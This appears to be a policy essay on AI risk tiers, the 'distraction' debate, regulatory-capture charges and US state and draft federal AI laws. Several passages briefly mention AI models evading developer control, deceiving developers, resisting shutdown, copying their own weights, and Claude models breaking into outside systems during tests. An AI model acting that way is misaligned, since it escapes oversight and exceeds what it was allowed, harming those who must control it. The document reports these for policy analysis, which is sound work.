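Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and his colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would do nothing about their own decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. The technology will also spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

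This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and expects society's ability to correct itself to weaken over time. Still, a small change in how people respond can make a large difference. Suppose that in the toy model society repairs a fixed share of the outstanding damage each year instead of a flat 5 points, so it repairs more as damage grows. At 25%, resilience drops below 70 in year 10. At 30%, resilience levels off at about 73 and the shock is never fatal. Nobody knows the real share, or whether it stays the same as AI spreads.

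Resistance may not be very reassuring either. The loom-breakers' direct impact was short-lived, and Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could become violent. He also warns of survivorship bias when we note that societies have often corrected themselves, because we might not be here to observe this if they had failed.

Some long-run evidence suggests that societies adapt. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population declines in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough index of population. Where declines were more frequent, populations withstood them better and recovered faster. Repeated declines seem to have strengthened these societies instead of weakening them further. But the typical decline lasted about a century, and in 86% of cases the index was still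 below its starting level when the decline ended. Prehistoric farmers also had much longer to adjust than people have with AI, which changes from year to year.

A society that recovers after a hundred years has not suffered an existential catastrophe. A further objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a collapse in one place can spread everywhere, as the disruption from Covid-19 did. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and help can travel through the same connections.

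*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction and the collapse of civilisation as separate outcomes. Accumulating harms explain collapse much better than extinction. Kulveit and colleagues have a better argument that the change would be permanent, because people would have lost the means of reversing it, such as the power to strike or withhold taxes.

Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. In the toy model, raising the threshold from 70 to 85 moves the collapse from year 11 to year 6, and lowering it to 50 delays the collapse until year 17. Without some estimate of the threshold, no period of stability, however long, could count against the hypothesis, because its defenders could always say that the collapse was still to come.

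### Measuring recovery

The best evidence that fragility can build up comes from archaeology, which also suggests a way to test for it. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, studied farming communities in what is now the south-western United States between about AD 500 and 1300. The rings in their building timber record the year people felled each tree and the climate while it grew. Five times, construction fell sharply and the communities changed markedly, usually in how they built and where they lived.

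Four of these breaks came in poor years for maize, and in the remaining one, construction fell before a drought began. Bad harvests can't be the whole explanation, because the first two breaks came in milder downturns than some that people had already lived through without a break. Those two fit the toy model, in which people can survive a shock at first but not later, except that these societies mostly reorganised and did not die out.

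Scheffer and colleagues looked for slow recovery as a warning sign. Suppose a drought disrupts life by 20 points. If the disruption halves every year, 2.5 points remain after three years, but if it shrinks by a fifth each year, about 10 remain. Slow recovery makes each year more like the one before, and it makes the swings larger because new shocks add to what is left of old ones. Both signs increased before four of the five breaks. Scheffer and colleagues estimate that chance would produce such a run of year-to-year similarity only about 0.4% of the time. However, tree-felling is an indirect measure of social trouble, and five breaks in one region is a small sample.

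Researchers could try the same test today by measuring how long markets, power networks or public trust take to return to normal after a disruption, and whether recovery slows as people use more AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes building such indicators by first defining the resilience researchers care about and the capacities behind it, then designing the measurements. If recovery times held steady or shortened while AI spread, that would count against the accumulative hypothesis. Many other things weaken institutions, so it would help to compare countries that adopt AI at different speeds.

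Measuring gradual disempowerment requires different data. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. Labour's share in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would stand out.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, provides some evidence about individual users. It found that some people apparently followed AI-written scripts word for word in personal decisions. Signs that a conversation could disempower the user became more common over time, at least in conversations where users had given feedback. The cause is uncertain, and people who give feedback may not be typical. Li and colleagues recommend experiments that change one feature of a chatbot, such as its memory, and follow people well beyond a single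 session.

Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations of how harms combine. These could show which combinations are dangerous, but as in the toy model, the answer would depend on the recovery rates used, which researchers would first have to measure.

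## Whether concern about the last tier crowds out the first

Many critics make the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Amodei's staged account is an obvious target because it lists bias and misinformation first but gives priority to the later risks.

### The complaint in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023), who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied a few days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but objected that it ignored exploited workers, "massive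 data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

They also argued that people who describe software as a powerful mind may blame the machine for what it does, when they should blame its builders. Someone could pay as much attention as ever to a biased hiring tool and still blame the wrong party.

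That June, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's comparison of doomsday talk to "a magician's sleight of hand". The editors thought the idea of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies, because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further and accused corporate AI labs of using pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

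Kamala Harris, then US vice president, took a milder line in London that November, as the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) asked whether it isn't also "existential" for a pensioner when a faulty algorithm ends his health cover, or for a family when biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison. This stretches the word a long way. But she wanted to add present harms to the agenda while keeping the others on it. She also called AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks profound threats that demand global action, and asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

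### What the argument has to prove

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that, if it does these things, it distracts from the real harms of today.

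For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of long-term risks had caused it, and whether present harms had lost attention as a result. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he isn't neutral, but readers can check the reasoning.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth, and think it more likely that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. This is plausible for the boom as a whole, but worry about the later tiers also helped to create one of the largest AI companies. Amodei's group left OpenAI partly over safety, and Rogelberg reports that the company they founded was worth $380 billion by February 2026, although investors might otherwise have given the money to its rivals. This doesn't show that present harms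 received less attention, since a rich company can also fund more work on bias.

AI executives are prominent in the debate, and several signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So did many academics and others with no financial interest in AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives have long dominated policy in other industries, and that tobacco and energy companies usually did so by playing down risks. Money and existing power probably explain AI executives' influence better than talk of extinction does.

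Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies consistently steer debate towards the future. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. But Google was responding to a public embarrassment and hadn't chosen the subject. Amodei's advice to governments in July 2023 is better evidence for the critics. He advised them to regulate for the AI of two years later rather than for what was happening then. He had a practical reason, and he described the short-term risks to the Senate the same month, but he was still advising governments to look past present harms.

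Concern about long-term risks mostly didn't draw lawmakers away from more immediate ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and in the second half of that year members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

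The Bletchley Park summit's programme is better evidence of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already working on bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues think an international meeting naturally focuses on global dangers, much as a climate summit spends little time on habitat loss.

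The second premise holds only if attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that this happens because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Attention is limited and does follow such cues, but the attention given to one AI risk could come from subjects unrelated to AI. Interest in one danger of a technology can also spread to its other dangers.

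Whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about bias also depends on how we measure the loss. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI each month, ten of them about bias. Extinction then becomes a popular subject, and the paper runs 150 stories a month, 14 of them about bias. Critics could point out that the share of stories about bias fell from 10% to about 9%, while defenders could point out that readers see four more of them than before.

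### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics accuse Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

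A month later, Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign that had used Claude, and Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Rogelberg reports that LeCun thought these people were using dubious studies to get open-source models, which anyone can download and run, "regulated out of existence".

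This charge is hard to reconcile with the one from *Nature*'s editors, who thought that fear weakens the case for regulation. Sacks and LeCun think fear produces too much regulation. Both charges could be right about different rules, since a company might welcome strict tests for very advanced models but resist disclosing its training data. A critic who makes both needs to say which rules each concerns. LeCun was also objecting to a warning about cyberattacks, which belong to the medium-term tier, so his complaint isn't really about talk of extinction.

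*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) responds to the claim about startups. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that hurting startups would make no sense because they are among its most important customers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that simple rules with such thresholds could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.

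This is a reasonable answer to Sacks but not to LeCun, since the exemption doesn't help a company as large as Meta that gives its models away. The dispute over open models returned in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

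Anthropic instead wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The same rule could still be harder on open models, because users can remove their safeguards and developers can't recall downloaded copies. A critic could call this an effective ban on open models, though a defender could answer that these risks are why such models need testing before release.

In August, Amodei called the choice between regulatory capture and wide distribution of AI a false one (Fortune, 2026). Sacks soon repeated his charge (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). A company can profit from a warning that is also true, so we can't judge whether the danger is real from either man's motives. In British government tests since then, AI models have broken into simulated company networks, so the warning about cyberattacks had some basis.

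### What the public worries about

The distraction argument predicts that people who read about extinction will worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't quietly change them to fit the results.

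Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

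The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. The last column is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
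| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas distraction would have had the opposite effect. Whatever people had read, they rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

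Only one result, from Study 2, supports the critics. People who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants and found a small rise instead. Its reported figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.3 points, so a real fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The paper's title is more definite than these mixed results, but the experiments make a large, consistent distraction effect unlikely, at least from reading a few headlines.

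The experiments test only part of the argument, however. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but a government with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The experiments also can't show whether years of coverage have the same effect as five headlines, or whether people blame machines for what companies do, as Gebru and colleagues feared.

Talk of extinction doesn't seem to move the public much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, and that risks to jobs and children had the most. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the statement and summit of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

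Trippenbach and Scala work for an advocacy group that wants to build public demand for AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. They note that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, officials and lobbyists largely decide what happens. If so, a message could fail with the public and still change policy, and we have to look for signs of distraction in budgets and institutions.

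### Money and researchers

Early grants show no sign that groups working on present harms lost money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of alarm about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's annual support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In London, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

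These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the alarm began. The groups might also have received even more without the alarm.

Research on AI's dangers divides into two camps, usually called safety and ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

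Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are less striking than they sound. They report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the camps, and they present this as a sign of fragility. But the figure is still 52.9% when they shuffle the labels at random, so most of it reflects how co-authorship works in general. About half of the authors with at least two papers had also used terms from both fields.

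In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined whether researchers in AI ethics and AI safety discuss each other's ideas. Of the 3,555 papers they sorted, 95.4% contained no substantial engagement with the other field. Only 32 were written to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were over four times as likely to do this as safety papers.

An AI model did most of the sorting, and its first scores agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A simpler count supports the main finding. It shows that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field, so the public quarrel between the camps is mostly missing from their research.

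None of this is evidence of crowding out. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 ethics papers and 2,874 safety papers. Researchers in two fields can ignore each other while both fields grow. To show that safety research took resources from ethics research, researchers would have to find people or grants moving from one to the other, or ethics projects that lost funding because a safety project won it.

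### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit. The institute's 2023 plans had included testing models for biased outputs. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

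With this change, the government was separating crime and national security from questions of fairness, and when the harms occur had little to do with it. Keeping the extreme dangers while dropping an everyday one looks like distraction, but the institute also gained a new team to study criminal misuse, which includes present harms such as fraud and child abuse images. The reference to freedom of speech suggests that ministers also didn't want the institute to appear to police opinions.

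The politics of that month support the same conclusion. Days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had said at a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. In its AI plan that July, the Trump administration called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk. Sacks, who helped write the plan, regards warnings about AI as fear-mongering. An administration can clearly drop bias from its agenda without being preoccupied with extinction.

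The British decision was therefore probably a separate political choice. Concern about extreme risks may still have made it easier, because ministers could cut the work on bias and leave the institute with plenty to do. Outsiders would need to see the government's internal discussions to know how much this mattered.

### The opposite complaint

Some philosophers think the critics are making the more dangerous mistake. Price and Connelly (2023) replied to *Nature*'s editorial within a month in *Nature and the Machines*. Price later developed the argument under the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it.

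Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough standard for AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so the risk is around one in 10 million per flight. He thinks the acceptable risk should be no higher for something that threatens the whole species.

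Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%. That is 500,000 times Price's limit. The survey answers are guesses, and the risk of a single flight isn't the same kind of quantity as the risk of a whole technology. But the guesses would have to be too high by an enormous factor for the danger to be dismissed by this standard.

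One objection is that anybody could then demand action by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, but replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny and that some of the field's leading scientists take them seriously. This is a persuasive reason to take the risk seriously, but it is much less help in dividing a budget, which also depends on whether the money would reduce the danger. People often know better how to fix a biased hiring tool than how to control a machine that doesn't exist yet. Price himself wants work on both kinds of problem.

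Because attention is limited, concern about present harms could also crowd out concern about future ones. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* suggests that if Congress passes a bill on chatbots, politicians will be able to say they have acted on AI while harder subjects such as cybersecurity, job automation and existential risk remain stalled.

### Work that serves both camps

Some writers think the two sets of problems need not compete. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Noema's essay, which is sceptical about extinction, also argues that work on present concerns could reduce longer-term dangers. Both arguments are close to Amodei's idea that nearer risks are practice for later ones, but they put work on present harms first for its own sake.

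Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that requires a model to both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups fairly. They want conferences to encourage joint papers and have reviewers from both fields judge them. They also suggest that each camp borrow the other's methods. Safety researchers' techniques for examining a model's inner workings could help ethics researchers find out why the model treats people differently. Ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help to decide whose values an AI should follow.

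Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more cautiously recommend that the two camps work together on shared problems, such as explaining a model's decisions and making training data more transparent, without trying to merge. The camps have different values, and staying separate lets each pursue ideas that the other might reject.

So far, joint work has covered only some of these problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 59 papers that bridged the fields. About three in ten of these dealt with moral reasoning, which is relevant to whose values a model should follow. None dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that kept to one field.

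Some priorities will conflict even if the camps cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but might do little to prevent a loss of control. A developer with time for only one project would have to decide which danger matters more.

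## Acting on the middle tier first

Governments can't give full attention to every danger at once either. In July 2023, Amodei advised the Senate to focus on the medium-term tier, and Anthropic has since helped turn some of his advice into law.

### Why the middle tier

Amodei gave the senators different reasons for not focusing on short-term and long-term risks. Short-term risks were "certainly important", but they were in the news every day and Congress was already considering proposals to deal with them. Long-term risks were "at least potentially real", but they were so abstract and distant that it was hard to make policy about them. The middle tier, large-scale misuse, was severe enough to threaten national security, and he forecast that it was two to three years away, about as long as he thought robust regulation would take.

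He summed this up as a combination of imminence and severity, but these don't fully explain his ranking. Bias was more imminent than a biological attack, and human extinction would be more severe. His ranking also relied on the policy judgements that other people were already attending to the first tier and that legislators could do little directly about the last.

The other two witnesses approached the last tier more directly. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told the senators that he had spent the past decade on the problem of how we can keep power over machines that will eventually be more powerful than us. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Bengio listed four things governments could act on: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems act as intended, how much raw intellectual power they have, and what they can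 do in the world. A legislator could use any of these against loss of control as well as misuse. For example, limits on what an AI agent may do online would restrict both an agent used by a criminal and one that doesn't follow its instructions.

Bengio also thought human-level AI might be only five years away, which worried him because people would need longer than that to prepare. Even a distant danger can need attention now if preparing for it takes long enough.

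### The ranking with invented numbers

The calculation in the table uses invented figures to show how much depends on what policy can achieve. Suppose we could measure each tier's expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its chance of happening in a given year.

| Tier | Expected harm per year | Share that policy can remove | Harm removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 10 | 50% | 5 |
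| Medium-term | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Long-term | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

On expected harm alone, the long-term tier would come first by a factor of 20. The medium-term tier leads in the last column because policy can remove a much larger share of its harm. But if policy could remove 2% of the long-term harm instead of 1%, the two tiers would be level, and at 3% the long-term tier would lead with a gain of 30.

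Nobody can tell 1% from 3% for a danger that has never happened. Amodei's claim that long-term risks are too abstract for direct legislation amounts to saying that the share is very low. Even a small error in that estimate could change the ranking.

His argument from imminence is better, because when a danger begins affects which law should come first. Suppose the 3% figure still holds and Congress can pass one law now and the other in three years. If both dangers already exist, postponing the long-term law allows 90 units of harm and postponing the medium-term law allows 60, so the long-term law should come first. If the long-term danger begins only in three years, postponing that law allows no extra harm, so the medium-term law should come first even though it removes less harm each year.

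Acting on the middle tier first works only if the later law will be just as good after a three-year wait. It also requires serious autonomy risks to arrive well after biological ones, but by June 2026 Amodei thought they might not be far behind.

The calculation also leaves out the political effort each measure takes. Suppose a law on biased hiring tools takes one unit of effort, because it can build on existing discrimination law, and a testing regime for advanced AI takes five. The law then removes 5 units of harm per unit of effort, and the testing regime removes 4. The short-term tier could therefore be the best place to start even if it comes last in the table.

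### What practice can teach

Another of Amodei's reasons for starting with nearer risks was that they would serve as practice for the long-term ones. This argument is most convincing for institutions. To test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, a government needs skilled evaluators, access to unreleased models and a way of making companies cooperate. It needs the same things to test whether a model will resist being switched off, even though the test itself is different.

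Much of the work on security also helps with the long-term risks. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, makes it harder for a foreign spy to copy them and for the model to copy itself. The two problems aren't identical, because the model already runs on the company's computers and, like a dishonest employee, may have permission to use many of them.

Filters against human misuse carry over less well to models with harmful aims of their own. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous germs works because the dangerous purpose comes from the user and usually shows in the request. If the harmful aim is the model's, the user's request may be innocent. Live monitoring of an agent's actions is more useful because it can catch a harmful action whether the user or the model intended it.

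People also learn from practice by making mistakes, but nobody could try again after a permanent loss of control. In his 2026 essay on policy, Amodei compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. But aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash before the next one. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, makes this objection to treating advanced AI like an ordinary workplace or chemical hazard, writing that some of the mistakes "cannot be undone".

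Amodei partly accepts this. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weapons-usable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and that governments may then need much stricter rules. He also notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because the attacker has a strong advantage and the damage could be far greater. So experience with one kind of misuse may not be enough to manage another, even in the same tier.

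### From testing to transparency

In 2023 Amodei made three recommendations to the Senate:

1. **Secure the supply chain.** The United States should keep chips, the machines that make them and trained models away from hostile countries and criminals.
2. **Test new models.** Developers should have to pass safety tests during training and before release, with national security risks first.
3. **Fund the science of testing.** Government researchers should develop better measurements, since nobody could yet find all of a model's dangerous behaviour in advance.

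The second proposal was demanding. Amodei told the senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

The first serious attempt at such a law was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Amodei had mixed feelings about it. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, he wrote in a December 2026 post that he had personally drafted several alternative structures for the bill and had phoned the governor about it.

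Anthropic then spent about two years asking mainly for transparency. Amodei explains in his 2026 essay that in 2023 and 2024 it wasn't clear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a detailed law might therefore have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He applies this reasoning to biological weapons as well as autonomous misbehaviour. That weakens the contrast he drew for the Senate, because by his later account the medium-term tier was also too uncertain for detailed rules.

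The indirect approach to the final tier didn't last long either. In an earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic wanted developers to explain how they would handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, as well as harm from AI systems that act on their own with the wrong aims.

### Two state laws

California passed a transparency law, SB 53, in September 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls it "much narrower" than SB 1047. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and protect their model weights.

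The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
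- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition groups the medium-term and long-term tiers together and leaves out the short-term one. Its words "single incident" also exclude accumulative risk, since a thousand small harms spread over ten years would not count, however much damage they did together.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reporting these incidents ought to help prepare for the last tier, but the law defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and clearly raises catastrophic risk.

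None of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests seems to meet this definition, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic published them anyway, but another developer could probably have kept similar cases to itself. Near misses are the safest way to learn about a failure too serious to allow even once, so a reporting rule that omits them misses many chances to learn.

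New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

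Both laws mostly require developers to do what the leading ones already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international attempts up to June 2026 and finds that modest measures of this kind became law, while the strictest proposals failed. Political feasibility therefore shaped these laws at least as much as any ranking of the dangers.

### Mandatory tests for four risks

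In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published with the essay, proposed that the largest developers test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and hire an independent evaluator to examine the results.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal |
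|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | Weapons and cyberattacks | Biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | No | No | Yes |
| Bias and misinformation | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside evaluation | Developers disclose how much they use | Developers disclose how much they use | Required |
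| Power to block a model | No | No | Yes, with several possible designs |

Anthropic chose these four because it thinks advanced AI could soon make each of them possible, and that the harm would be severe and hard to undo. Amodei's two criteria in 2023 were how soon a risk could arise and how severe it would be. Adding irreversibility gives more weight to the last tier. Loss of control now has its own test. The company now advises dealing with the middle and last tiers together, rather than putting the middle tier first.

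Short-term risks have become less prominent. In 2023 Amodei suggested that the tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, but none of these is among the four risks. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out. A test before release can't show how a hiring tool will treat applicants once an employer has written its own instructions. A government that could block a model for spreading misinformation could also abuse that power against its critics, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism even for the four risks.

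But developers could measure bias and publish the results without giving anyone the power to block a model because of them. Researchers have already run tens of thousands of paired hiring tests on ordinary models, so the cost can't be the main obstacle. Anthropic does propose to leave state laws on other subjects alone. It wants federal law to override state law only on the matters the federal rules cover, and only if those rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.

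### The leaked bill

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Many AI safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

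Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go through several steps to block a model:

1. The Commerce Department concludes that the model poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, the threshold reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).
2. The department takes the case to a federal court and makes its own detailed argument, separate from anything an independent evaluator has found.
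3. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and weighs the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Hashim (2026) sets out the main objections to the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also override state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53 and RAISE, while giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe. Any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

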